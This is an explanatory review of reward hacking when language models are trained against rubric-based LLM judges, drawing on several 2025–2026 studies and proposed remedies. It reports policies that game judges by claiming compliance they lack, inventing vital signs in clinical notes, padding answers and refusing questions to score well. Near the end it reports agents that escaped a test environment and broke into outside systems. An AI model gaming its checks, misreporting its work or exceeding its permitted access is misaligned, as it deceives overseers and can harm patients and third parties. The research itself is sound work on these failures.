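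ReVeR divides criteria into hard rules, which an answer either meets or fails, and principles, which receive 0 to 100 points. The score is

$$S = h + \frac{\bar{p}}{101}$$

where $h$ is the number of hard rules that the answer meets and $\bar{p}$ is its average number of points for the principles. The second part is always less than 1, so no amount of polish can make up for a broken rule. Take the three answers to the question about ibuprofen, with one hard rule (tell the parent not to give it) and two principles (explain the link with naproxen, suggest an alternative). The blunt "Do not give ibuprofen" scores 1 even with no points for the principles. The well-explained answer that recommends 10 ml scores 0.89 if it gets 90 points for each of them. Under Gunjal and colleagues' weighted sum, the two had tied.

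The order is now right, but GRPO can still reinforce the dangerous answer. If the group also contains two copies of the bare answer "Give 10 ml", which scores 0, the advantages are 1.11 for the safe answer, 0.88 for the well-explained dangerous one and −1.00 for each bare one. The dangerous answer becomes less likely only when enough answers in the group follow the rule.

Liu and Wang report that policies trained with ReVeR did better overall than policies trained with pairwise rubric judges twice its size. The gain was largest in instruction following, as one would expect, because a program can count words and search for forbidden terms. Among the pairwise judges, the most worrying result came from the one that agreed best with preference labels. The policy trained against it with GRPO learned to assert that it had complied, and it scored below its starting model on IFEval, a test that checks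 constraints by program.

Training can also make the rubrics worse. Liu and Wang used reinforcement learning to train a rubric writer to produce criteria that reproduce preference labels. The judge then predicted preferences better, but the rubrics became less like those written by experts, which a developer measuring only preference accuracy would have missed.

Programs help much less with judging quality. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of judges that use tools and collect their own evidence, compares five such judges and finds uneven gains on preference tests.

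### Remedies that moved the problem

*Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) shows that policies can exploit even a reward for sticking to the evidence, which seems harder to fool than a reward for general quality. When a system searches documents before answering, its reward can be the share of its sentences that a trained grader decides the retrieved passages support. Policies can raise this share by copying from the passages, because a copied sentence is almost certain to count as supported. Sentences that Qwen3.5-9B wrote itself were unsupported 3.7 times as often as those it copied, and for Llama 3.1 8B the ratio was 3.2.

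Two common remedies led the policy to exploit the reward in other ways. A KL penalty kept copying at its original level, but refusals more than doubled and the remaining answers became shorter and less informative. A direct penalty for copying made the policy decline most questions. The reward favours saying less, because an answer with nine supported sentences out of ten scores 0.9, while a single safe sentence that says almost nothing scores 1. The researchers therefore propose giving credit only for sentences that are supported, are not copied and contribute to answering the question, which blocks all three exploits they had observed.

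A second case comes from medicine, where an exploited judge could do real harm. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) trained a model to write clinical notes against a cheap judge, and then measured the notes with a reference score from 0 to 18 and counted invented facts:

| Judge used in training | Reference score | Notes with a substantive invention | Notes with three or more invented vital signs |
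|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 12.36 | 71.9% | 0.8% |
| Uncorrected judge | 10.25 | 90.3% | 22.1% |
| Judge corrected with notes from the original model | 10.70 | 90.3% | 17.4% |
| Judge corrected with notes chosen by the new method | 12.62 | 65.3% | 0.2% |

Training against the uncorrected judge taught the model to make up measurements such as blood pressure, presumably because more details made a note look more complete. Correcting the judge by checking it on notes from the original model barely helped. Those notes seldom contained three invented measurements, so the judge had few examples from which to learn that such notes are bad.

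The proposed method, envelope sampling, draws its notes from a different distribution, and training with the judge corrected by those notes no longer led the model to invent things. Each correction used only eight notes, so the result depended on which notes were chosen. In this case the correction prevented a good deal of harm but produced little improvement, since the best result was only 0.26 points above the untrained model. These figures come from a single training run.

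## When the rubric leaves out what matters

Most of those policies exploited a judge's mistakes, such as its high marks for refusals. But a judge can apply every criterion correctly and still give the worse answer the higher reward if the rubric omits what makes that answer worse. A more accurate judge would not fix this. To tell the two problems apart, researchers have to compare the training judge with better judges that use the same rubric, and then ask the better judges which answer they prefer without the rubric.

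Mahmoud and colleagues made both comparisons. They work at Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers. The team includes Gunjal, who led the work on *Rubrics as Rewards*.

### One judge in training and three outside it

They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 scientific prompts, using rubrics from RubricHub. For each field, they did two training runs that differed only in the judge. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, which Gunjal and colleagues had used, and the strong judge was gpt-oss-120b. A panel of three newer models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) also graded answers throughout training, but their grades did not affect the reward.

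On answers from the untrained policy, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of the medical criteria and 75.8% of the scientific ones. The strong judge agreed on 92.1% in both subjects. Most of the weak judge's errors were in giving credit where the panel's majority did not. In science, it wrongly credited 19.8% of criteria and wrongly rejected 4.4%.

The two judges' scores were closer together when Mahmoud and colleagues compared them with human experts on a different set of answers. In medicine, the weak judge had a macro-F1 (the F1 score averaged over passes and fails) of 76.3 and the strong judge 80.2, while the panel's members scored between 79.7 and 80.9. The strong judge therefore matched the experts about as well as the panel's members did, and where it differs from the panel, experts would not necessarily agree with the panel. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore treat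 the panel as a stronger reference, not as the truth.

### Judge errors that grew with training

To see what training was teaching the policy, they looked only at new credit, meaning criteria that the training judge accepted at one checkpoint but had rejected 25 steps earlier. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit that the whole panel rejects:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel judges reject}}{\text{weight of all newly credited criteria}}$$

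Suppose the training judge newly credits three criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2. If all three panel judges reject the criterion with weight 5, but only two reject the one with weight 3, the rate is 5/10, or 50%. The measure is conservative because it counts only unanimous rejections.

| Subject | Training judge | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% |
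| Medicine | gpt-oss-120b | Stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Science | gpt-oss-120b | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

By the end of the medical run, the weak judge was giving nearly two-thirds of its new credit for things that no panel judge could find in the answers. With policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, this share also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points, so using a more capable policy did not avoid the problem.

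Part of the rise may come from how the rate is calculated. Answers vary from one sample to the next, so some criteria gain credit by chance at every checkpoint, and errors make up a larger share of new credit once real improvements become rare. The panel's scores are firmer evidence. In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel's score rose from 0.246 to 0.379 by step 250, then slipped to 0.360 by step 450, while the training judge's score kept rising. The same policy's HealthBench score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277, losing about a fifth of its gain. The policy trained with the strong judge peaked at 0.319 on HealthBench and was still at 0.316 at step 450.

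The four runs produced 53,447 wrong credits. GPT-5.4 described why each one happened, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three types. One invented criterion for the ibuprofen question can illustrate all three: "Explains that a child who reacted to naproxen may react to ibuprofen, and tells the parent not to give it."

- **Partial credit (36.0%):** The judge accepts an answer that meets only part of the criterion, such as one that explains the link and then recommends 10 ml.
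- **Unstated content (34.6%):** The judge credits something that the answer only implies. It might take "check with a pharmacist first" as an instruction not to give ibuprofen.
- **Loose matching (29.4%):** The judge accepts a related statement in place of the required one, such as a general warning about ibuprofen's side effects.

The judges' instructions already required an answer to meet every part of a criterion, so repeating this would probably not stop them from giving credit for partly met criteria, but splitting compound criteria into separate ones might. The weak judge gave about seven times as many wrong credits as the strong one, but the mix of errors was nearly the same, which suggests that the strong judge has the same weaknesses to a lesser degree.

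### A warning sign in the policy's own probabilities

Asking three frontier models about every criterion is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also propose an alarm that needs no judge. At each checkpoint, they put the rubric in the policy's prompt and had it write ten answers to each question. They then calculated how probable those same answers were for the policy when its prompt contained only the question. The self-internalization gap is the difference, averaged over tokens and answers:

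$$\Delta = \text{average of } \left[\log p(\text{token} \mid \text{question}) - \log p(\text{token} \mid \text{question and rubric})\right]$$

If the tokens have a typical probability of 0.60 with the rubric and 0.45 without it, the gap is $\log(0.45/0.60) = -0.29$. If training raises the probability without the rubric to 0.54, the gap shrinks to −0.11. What the policy writes without the rubric is then closer to what it would write with it.

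In all four runs, the gap correlated strongly with the panel's score (between 0.91 and 0.97). It came nearest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. The training judge's score did not show when the panel's score peaked, since it was highest at or near the end of every run.

Training seems largely to have taught the model to predict what the rubrics would contain, since it could already write most of what they reward. In medicine, the untrained model scored 0.75 with the panel when its prompt included the rubric. Without the rubric in the prompt, training against the weak judge never raised the score above 0.38.

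The alarm cannot detect a bad rubric because it measures progress towards answers written to satisfy that rubric. If satisfying the rubric makes answers worse, the gap will close anyway. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap was still closing near the end of training, but a different comparison suggested that the answers had become worse.

### Better with the rubric, worse without it

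For that run, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the final trained model's answers with the original model's on 500 prompts. The panel of three models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when judging with the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when judging without it. Weak judges cannot explain the reversal, since the same models gave both verdicts.

Without the rubric, the panel also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

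| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The trained model improved only on completeness. Its average answer had grown from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

These judges had no rubric for the individual prompt, but their general instructions favoured the original model's style. The judges had to rate conciseness as one of five qualities, and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter answer that was fully accurate. That is reasonable guidance for medical advice, but judges with other instructions might have penalised length less. The lower marks for factual correctness are harder to attribute to a preference for one style.

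The result was also milder on other questions. When the panel judged the same policy's answers to HealthBench prompts, the original model won 57% of the comparisons in which both kinds of judging had a majority winner, compared with 82% on the study's own prompts. Mahmoud and colleagues link the milder effects to HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, but the policy never trained on those rubrics and the judges did not see them. A simpler explanation is that the answers' length grew less, by a factor of 1.7 instead of 2.8.

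Training with a stronger judge reduced the damage. When GPT-5.4 rated quality without a rubric, overall quality in medicine fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively. But even in the best of the four runs, the trained model won only 37.6% of comparisons with the model before training.

No people chose between the two models' answers, so we don't know whether doctors or patients would agree with the judgments made with the rubric or those made without it. The experts' agreement with the panel concerned single criteria, not whole answers. The closest human evidence points the other way, since Goel and colleagues' experts preferred the rubric-trained research plans. However, Goel and colleagues penalised long plans, and Mahmoud and colleagues describe no such penalty. There was also only one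 training run for each combination of subject, judge and policy size, so we don't know how much the results would vary across repeated runs.

### Why one more claim usually pays

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the cause is what the criteria reward. They had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from the 500 rubrics. Criteria that reward an answer for including something carried 90.2% of the weight. Nearly half of the total weight was for specific statements, and the rest of the 90.2% was for lists, topics, disclaimers and style. Criteria that require an answer to avoid errors or other faults carried only 8.6%.

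For example, one question in RubricHub asks for the typical age range of children who get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation common in toddlers. A good answer takes one sentence, but the rubric has 16 criteria. Some require a section titled "Upper Age Limit", a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors, the exact phrase "ligament laxity", and two medical synonyms used at least twice each. Two criteria reward a brief and focused answer, but a policy can fail those and still earn credit for the others.

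The same thing can happen with false claims. Take an invented rubric for the ibuprofen question and two answers:

- Short answer: "Do not give ibuprofen. It is related to naproxen and could cause another asthma attack. Ask a pharmacist whether paracetamol is suitable."
- Long answer: the same, followed by "If your child has already taken some, watch for wheezing, coughing and a tight chest. A reaction always starts within five minutes, so after that your child is safe."

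The last sentence is false and dangerous, because a reaction can begin an hour or more after the dose.

| Criterion | Weight | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the parent not to give ibuprofen | 5 | yes | yes |
| Explains that the two drugs are related | 3 | yes | yes |
| Advises asking a pharmacist or doctor | 3 | yes | yes |
| Names a possible alternative | 2 | yes | yes |
| Lists at least three signs of a reaction | 3 | no | yes |
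| Mentions how soon a reaction can start | 2 | no | yes |
| Contains no incorrect medical statement | 2 | yes | no |
| Reward | 20 | 15/20 = 0.75 | 18/20 = 0.90 |

The judge has applied the rubric correctly. The long answer gains 5 points for the added content and loses 2 for the error, so GRPO favours it. The accuracy criterion would need a weight above 5 to reverse the order. An answer can also fail that criterion only once, so false statements after the first don't lower its score.

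Measurements from training partly fit this account. By weight, answers went from meeting 27.6% of inclusion criteria to 42.5%, and from meeting 51.6% of avoidance criteria to 49.6%. Disclaimers increased most, from 25.6% to 60.4%. When answers to a given prompt met more inclusion criteria, they tended to contain more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more incorrect claims (0.20).

But the proportion of claims that were wrong barely changed with the number of inclusion criteria met (−0.01). The longer answers contained more errors mainly because they made more claims, both true and false. Whether the longer answers are worse depends on how much an extra error harms the reader, and in medicine one error can outweigh a good deal of extra information.

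All of this evidence is correlational, as Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge. To show that the imbalance causes the decline, they would have to train on the same prompts with more weight on avoiding errors. Simply adding negative criteria may not work, since that made Li and colleagues' policy worse.

### Rubrics that demand an unsupported answer

A generated rubric can also contain a criterion that is wrong. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) looked for such rubrics using 169 questions that have no honest definite answer. Each question comes with a few documents and asks for a conclusion that they do not support. In one case, the documents report no trials of ivermectin for preventing COVID-19 infection and only very uncertain evidence for treating patients in hospital. The question asks for a single percentage for the probability that the drug prevents those outcomes.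 An honest answer is that the documents give no basis for one.

A Claude Sonnet model wrote a rubric for this question that awarded up to 20 of its 100 points for answering "0.0%", on the grounds that no trials had taken place. A Claude Opus model, instructed to score as highly as possible, answered 0.0%. The judge gave this answer 100 points and the honest one 36. The rubric counted a lack of evidence as evidence that the drug has no effect, so a judge that followed it more carefully would have made the same error.

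Qin and colleagues counted a rubric as exploited if a dishonest answer scored at least as high as the honest one. They tested rubrics from eleven models on 150 questions, and the share exploited ranged from 8% for Claude Opus 5 to 26% for GPT-5.4-mini. For three Claude models, most of the exploited rubrics were for questions where the documents contained too little evidence, with rates between 52% and 60%, and none were for questions with a false premise.

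They also selected 45 harder questions on which earlier rubrics had often failed. On these, a generic instruction to reward decisive answers failed 64% of the time, and rubrics from seven of the eleven models failed more often. Qin and colleagues suggest that specific criteria guide the attacker. A requirement to "state the probability", for example, shows the attacker exactly which unsupported claim to make.

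The exact rates are unreliable because they depend on which model checks the answers for dishonesty. For one set of 45 rubrics and answers, the share counted as exploited was 33% with Claude Opus 5 as the checker, 67% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 76% with GPT-5.6 Sol. Rubrics built from the benchmark's own lists of permitted and forbidden claims never failed in 45 attempts. This shows better rubrics are possible, but the test was not independent because the model checking for dishonesty used the same lists.

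Adding a general instruction to reward faithfulness to the evidence helped somewhat. On the 45 harder questions, the failure rate fell from 36% to 22% for Claude Opus 5, from 42% to 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 67% to 49% for Claude Sonnet 5. With so few questions, only the drop for Claude Sonnet 5 is clearly larger than chance would produce, and even that is uncertain after allowing for three comparisons.

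In a small test without an attacker, Qin and colleagues had an ordinary model, which could not see the rubric, write five answers to each of 18 questions. For 13 questions at least one answer was honest, and the rubric always gave the top score to an honest one. For the other five, every answer was dishonest, so no rubric could have selected a good one. The rubrics worked on ordinary answers but failed on answers designed to exploit them. Qin and colleagues did not train a policy, which would fall somewhere between these two cases because it does not see the rubric but every update favours whatever scored well.

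### Scoring on a random part of the rubric

Many rubrics repeat general criteria such as "well organised", and a policy can learn a template that satisfies them on every prompt. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, reduce the reward for such templates by ignoring a random part of each rubric at every training step. If they drop half the criteria, a tidy summary that satisfies only "well organised" earns credit about half the time. They score all answers in a GRPO group on the same remaining criteria, because otherwise an answer could score higher just because its criteria were easier.

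They trained Qwen3 models on RubricHub prompts with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they tested the policy on different prompts, with the far more expensive Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the reference judge. The results for the 8-billion-parameter policy were as follows:

| Subject | Criteria dropped | Best reference score | Average at steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | None | 31.2% | 28.2% |
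| Medicine | 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% |
| Medicine | 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% |
| Science | None | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| Science | 30% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| Science | 50% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

The main benefit of dropout comes late in training. With half the criteria dropped, the science policy still fell by 16.4 points from its peak by step 600, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. A developer who could stop at the right moment would gain only 0.3 points from dropout in medicine and 2.3 in science. But recognising that moment takes a reference judge, while dropout adds no judge calls and hardly changed the score on the full training rubrics. Dropping 60% of the criteria was worse than dropping none, perhaps because too little of the rubric remained.

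Part of the decline in science may have occurred simply because some answers were cut short and lost points. Late in the run without dropout, every answer reached the length limit.

The gains are also uncertain because nearly every figure comes from one run. The exception is the 4-billion-parameter medical policy with half the criteria dropped. It scored 26.2% in one run, 3 points above the run without dropout, but a repeat of the same set-up scored 23.1%, which is no gain.

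That variation also affects the results for a refinement called block dropout, which drops criteria with similar wording together. The idea is sound. If two criteria repeat one requirement and each is dropped independently half the time, both disappear only 25% of the time, so the requirement usually still earns a reward. Dropping them as a pair removes the requirement half the time. Yang, Guo and colleagues report that block dropout beat ordinary dropout in both subjects at all three model sizes. But for the 4-billion-parameter medical policy, that holds only for the later run of each method. In the earlier runs, ordinary dropout scored 1.1 points higher.

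Dropout cannot add a criterion that is missing from the rubric. In the ibuprofen example, dropping half the criteria would remove the only check on accuracy half the time, and the long answer would still score higher on average. The experiment could not detect such a problem either, because the reference judge also graded by rubric.

### Finding the missing criteria

Other methods try to improve the rubric itself. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) observes that training pushes a policy towards the highest-scoring answers, so a reward does more harm by confusing good answers with excellent ones than by confusing poor answers with mediocre ones. The paper therefore uses a language model to write a rubric for each prompt from examples of high-reward answers. These examples need not come from the policy, and the paper argues that the rubrics still generalise because they ignore irrelevant features of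 the examples.

Comparing strong answers can reveal criteria that a rubric lacks, but it doesn't necessarily reveal missing penalties. RubricHub developed its rubrics partly through such a comparison, and they still mostly reward answers for what they include.

Rubrics can also change during training. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), OpenAI's o3-mini compares eight pairs of answers and extracts new criteria from them. Mahmoud and colleagues use this method because, they argue, a rubric written in advance can miss faults that appear only as the policy changes. They cite *DR Tulu* (2025), which uses evolving rubrics to train a model for long research tasks, for the same argument. For example, if the policy started to claim that every reaction begins within five minutes, comparing its answer with one that lacked the claim could produce a criterion against it.

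In the online experiments, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did better with the added criteria than with fixed human rubrics or an overall score from a judge. The evaluation used fixed rubrics that contained none of the new criteria, so the policy could not gain merely by learning to satisfy the added criteria. But the evaluation rubrics could still have the same omissions as the original ones.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, look for gaps in the rubric before training begins. In their method, RubricArmor, one model writes an answer that meets every criterion in the current rubric but contains a serious flaw. If the question asks for the capital of France, the answer might name Paris but place France in Asia. A separate judge confirms that the flaw is real and matters. Another model then revises the rubric, and the revision is kept only if the flawed answer loses reward and a reviewer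 approves the new criteria. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested the rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs in which one answer was known to be better or labelled as better. Rubrics written in one attempt picked the better answer 70.1% of the time on average, compared with 74.0% for rubrics made with the method of *Chasing the Tail* and 77.1% for repaired rubrics. The improvement depended on the attacker writing actual flawed answers. When it only described possible flaws, the figure was 71.7%. The improvement did not come from a longer checklist, since the rubrics grew only from 4.36 to 4.66 criteria in one of the tests.

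Which model wrote the rubric mattered even more. On JudgeBench, where one of two answers is correct, repair raised the accuracy of rubrics by Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite from 62.1% to 73.6%. Rubrics that DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote in one attempt reached 83.5%, and repair raised them to 87.5%. A stronger model may solve the problem and include the right answer in its criteria, which would help less with questions that have no single answer.

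Yang, Zhang and colleagues then trained three policies with rubrics for 2,000 chatbot requests. The repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, though length complicates the picture. These are the shares of AlpacaEval comparisons that the policies won, before and after a statistical correction for longer answers:

| Policy and rubrics | Uncorrected | Corrected for length |
|---|---|---|
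| Qwen2.5-3B, before training | 16.5% | 15.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, *Chasing the Tail* | 23.6% | 22.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, RubricArmor | 25.1% | 24.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before training | 27.7% | 28.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, *Chasing the Tail* | 40.0% | 31.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RubricArmor | 39.6% | 33.6% |

The correction made almost no difference for the smaller policy. For the larger one, it reduced RubricArmor's gain from 11.9 points to 4.7 and the gain from *Chasing the Tail* from 12.3 to 3.0. Repairing the rubrics seems to have helped, but the larger policy still won partly by giving longer answers. GPT-4.1 judged these tests, so they do not show whether people would prefer the results.

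RubricArmor also depends on a judge to confirm each flaw by recognising a bad answer that the rubric has passed. If the judge accepts the false claim that every reaction starts within five minutes, the repaired rubric will still have no criterion against telling a parent this.

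## Does the criticism of RLHF apply again?

Padded medical answers and refusals that earn top marks resemble what critics of RLHF had warned about. The argument that their criticism applies again has four steps:

1. The reward is the output of a learned model.
2. That model makes errors that a policy can learn to trigger.
3. Long training makes answers that trigger those errors more common.
4. Critics of RLHF objected to exactly this.

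If all four hold, replacing a reward model with a judge and a rubric does not escape the criticism.

### Karpathy and Millidge

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who worked at OpenAI in its early years, has applied this reasoning to both methods. In an August 2024 comment that Willison (2024) quotes, he called the reward model of RLHF "just a vibe check". He argued that it scores what raters seem to like, and that developers can't run RLHF for long because the policy quickly learns to game the reward model.

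Karpathy made almost the same argument about judges in October 2025, in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. Patel had asked why developers don't reward each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. Karpathy replied that laboratories try to do this with language-model judges, but that the judges have billions of parameters and are "gameable". He thought training against one might work for 10 or 20 training steps, but not for 100 or 1,000.

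Karpathy's example was a training run on mathematics problems in which the reward jumped to a perfect score. The solutions began sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh", which the judge scored at 100%. The judge had not been trained on such text, so it had not been trained to give it a low score. Developers can add the string to the judge's training data with a score of zero, but he expects the retrained judge to have other weaknesses of the same kind.

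Karpathy was discussing a judge of mathematics and did not mention rubrics. His argument doesn't depend on anyone's taste, since no rater would prefer "dhdhdhdh". His step counts are too low to serve as a general limit, because the reference judge's score in the medical run of Yang, Guo and colleagues rose until about step 240. Steps are also a poor unit for such a limit, because a higher learning rate lets each step move the policy further.

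Beren Millidge, who also writes about AI, argues more broadly in an August 2026 post that reward hacking is misspecification: the policy learns to do what the reward function actually favours, and the developers don't like the result. A program that checks only the final answer gives the same reward to an honest solution and to one copied from a stolen answer key. Millidge writes that adding a learned reward model, or a monitor that reads the policy's reasoning, "will definitely work to some extent", because learned models are more flexible than fixed rules. But he calls this "just the same old problem", because training then raises the combined score of the program, the reward model and the monitor, and that score is still not what the developers want.

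Karpathy and Millidge agree about what long training does, but Karpathy blames the size and complexity of the judge, while Millidge blames a lack of information about what people want. Millidge's explanation also applies to programs, so if he is right, the problem is less specific to RLHF.

### Narrow criteria leave less to judgement

An evaluator needs much less judgment to check whether an answer tells the parent not to give ibuprofen than to decide which answer is better. A defender of rubrics can therefore accept that the judge is a learned model but argue that its preferences affect the reward less.

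Gunjal and colleagues took answers that practitioners had approved for about 3,000 HealthBench prompts and made an altered version of each. Judges of every size gave the approved answer the higher score more often when they had a rubric, and small judges improved most. Policies trained with rubrics also did better, scoring between 0.250 and 0.279 depending on the judge, compared with 0.220 to 0.254 for policies trained with unguided ratings. Gunjal and colleagues add that rubrics made the results more consistent across judges, but the gain was small, since scores varied by 0.029 with rubrics and 0.034 without them.

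However, the errors that remained with narrow criteria were still systematic. Late in Yang, Guo and colleagues' medical run without dropout, the training judge gave credit on about 40% of criteria where the reference judge gave none. The opposite disagreement never exceeded 3.1%. The policy can learn to exploit such consistent leniency. The first step of the argument therefore holds in a weaker form. Less of the reward depends on the judge's opinion, but enough does to affect what the policy learns.

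### Better judges and readable rubrics

Developers can also repair a grader's errors once they find them. Karpathy grants that several rounds of repair would probably make new weaknesses harder to find. Better judges also help, since the policies that Mahmoud and colleagues trained against a strong judge exploited it much less.

Another advantage of rubrics is that people can read them. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI write that reward models can learn sycophancy and superficial style preferences from their training data, in ways that developers don't fully understand. Their method, ARGO, uses reinforcement learning to turn a reward model into a readable rubric.

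*RubricArmor* presents repairing rubrics before training as a complement to defences that work during training. This is more cautious than claiming that a repaired rubric is safe, and the caution is justified because a repair tested on a few cases may not work on others. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) gives an example from work on self-improving agents. The researchers adjusted a judge's prompt until its verdicts exactly matched human labels in 80% of cases on a set of 15 code directories. On the full set of 54 repositories, the same prompt matched the labels in only 51.9% of cases.

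Repair therefore reduces the number of errors a policy can exploit but does not guarantee that none remain. Developers also cannot tell from a readable rubric how the judge will apply it. They could find and delete a criterion that gave points for agreeing with the user, but the rubric would not show them that the judge accepts "dhdhdhdh" as proof.

### Cheap judges that trained good policies

The strongest evidence against the argument suggests that the errors of many judges do little harm. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) screened 52 models as judges and selected 12 to use in training. They trained Qwen3 policies on medical questions from HealthBench and on legal and financial questions from a similar collection, PRBench. Three frontier models that had given no rewards during training then graded the results.

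Averaged over all the tests of the 8-billion-parameter policy, training with the open model Gemma 4 26B as the judge produced 95% of the improvement achieved with the best judge tried, and the policy scored 1 point lower. Grading 1,000 HealthBench tasks cost $0.45 with Gemma and $133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the reference judges. On HealthBench, the policy scored 0.45 when trained with Gemma and 0.46 when trained with the far more expensive Grok 4.20.

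A judge's agreement with the reference judges was again an incomplete guide to the result:

| Training judge | Agreement with the reference judges (F1) | 8B policy on hard HealthBench questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.83 | 0.34 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3 8B, the same model as the untrained policy | About 0.76 | Below the untrained policy |
| LFM2 24B | 0.54 | Low, but above the untrained policy |

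Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B agreed with the reference judges about equally often, but training with one as the judge produced one of the best policies, while training with the other produced a policy worse than no training.

These results show that a policy trained against an imperfect judge need not soon get worse. They are weaker evidence about long training, since the runs lasted about 101 steps. In the medical run of Yang, Guo and colleagues, the reference score was also still rising at that point. Their learning rate was a fifth of that of Plesner and colleagues, so the same number of steps may mean a different amount of training.

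Plesner and colleagues did not specifically test whether policies could exploit the judges, and they chose Gemma as their example after seeing how its policies scored. Their reference judges are also language models. Two rubric experts checked 50 of Claude Opus 4.6's verdicts and found no errors, but that result is compatible with an error rate of up to about 6%.

### Stopping in time

If a policy improves before it gets worse, a developer can stop training when it is at its best. The medical runs of Yang, Guo and colleagues peaked at almost the same reference score with and without dropout, so a developer who stopped at the peak would not have needed dropout.

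The peak is hard to recognise. *Lecture 9*, from a course that accompanies the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains why held-out data, the usual test for overfitting, doesn't help. In ordinary overfitting, a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. In overoptimisation, the reward also rises on held-out prompts, because the policy has become better at earning it. Users' satisfaction falls, but the reward model doesn't measure that.

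Testing a rubric-trained policy on new prompts with the same judge has the same weakness. Yang, Guo and colleagues could see the peak because Claude Sonnet 4.6 also graded the answers. They argue that greater strictness on Claude's part can't explain the peak, because a constantly stricter judge would give lower scores throughout, and its scores would not start to fall while the training judge's kept rising. This rules out a fixed bias in either judge, but a reference judge's errors could still change as the answers change, as happened with the refusals that fooled gpt-oss-120b.

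Claude cost at least 20 times as much per token as the training judge. That is affordable for occasional checks, but developers of the most capable models have no stronger judge to use. Early stopping therefore limits the harm only where some outside standard is available. RLHF users have also long stopped training early for the same reason, so it is not an advantage over RLHF.

### Programs fail too

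Policies also exploit programs, as Helff and colleagues showed with the train puzzles. The critics of RLHF may therefore have mistaken a fault of imperfect rewards in general for a fault of learned preferences. Millidge takes a similar position, which is largely right about overoptimisation. But an objection to RLHF that also applies to programs can still apply to rubric rewards, so this reply broadens the criticism without answering it.

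Programs are still easier to check than judges after a repair. Anyone can read a repaired program to see which answers it now rejects, but retraining a judge changes a network with billions of parameters, and nobody can list what the new version will accept.

People also have to know what counts as an exploit. A list of train names is plainly not a rule, but it is less clear whether an answer that adds six warnings to please a judge is thorough or padded. Millidge points out that there may be no correct verdict on such ambiguous answers to train the reward model on. Even perfect engineering would not supply one, because people would first have to decide what they want.

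He thinks improvement is possible. In the incident he discusses, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into outside systems. By his account, their task was impossible because the necessary files were missing, and the checker could not recognise this. Any judge asked whether breaking into another company's systems was acceptable would have said no, but the reward didn't use that information. He proposes letting agents appeal against impossible tasks, keeping an archive of past exploits, using several independently trained checkers, and auditing a random sample of the results, though he accepts that every checker would remain fallible.

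The four-step argument therefore succeeds, but it covers only optimisation, which is one of the four criticisms of RLHF. The other three need separate answers.

### Which criticisms carry over

The criticism that **the learned reward fails under optimisation** carries over most directly. Yang, Guo and colleagues compare their curves with those Gao and colleagues measured for reward models, in which the true score also rose, peaked and fell. The decline is slower with a better judge, and a short run may end before the decline begins. These are differences of degree, and larger reward models also delayed the decline in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

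**The reward favours what looks good.** This criticism still applies, but in a different form. A policy trained by RLHF can gain reward by flattering the person who rates it. A rubric that physicians wrote in advance gives no points for agreeing with the user, so it should weaken that incentive. But an answer looks good to a rubric judge when it covers many points, includes the expected warnings and claims to have met the criteria.

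*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) calls this rubric exploitation and gives disclaimers as an example. A criterion may reward answers that advise the user to consult a healthcare provider before acting. A policy can add that advice to every answer, regardless of the specific danger in each case. The parent who asks about ibuprofen would then be told to see a doctor whether or not the answer identified the risk. This advice may still help the parent, which is why the judge's preference for it looks reasonable.

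**The evaluators' competence limits the policy.** This criticism is weaker where an expert can write down in advance what a good answer contains, because the judge then only has to check for it. An hour of the expert's time can also help grade thousands of answers, whereas a preference label covers only one comparison.

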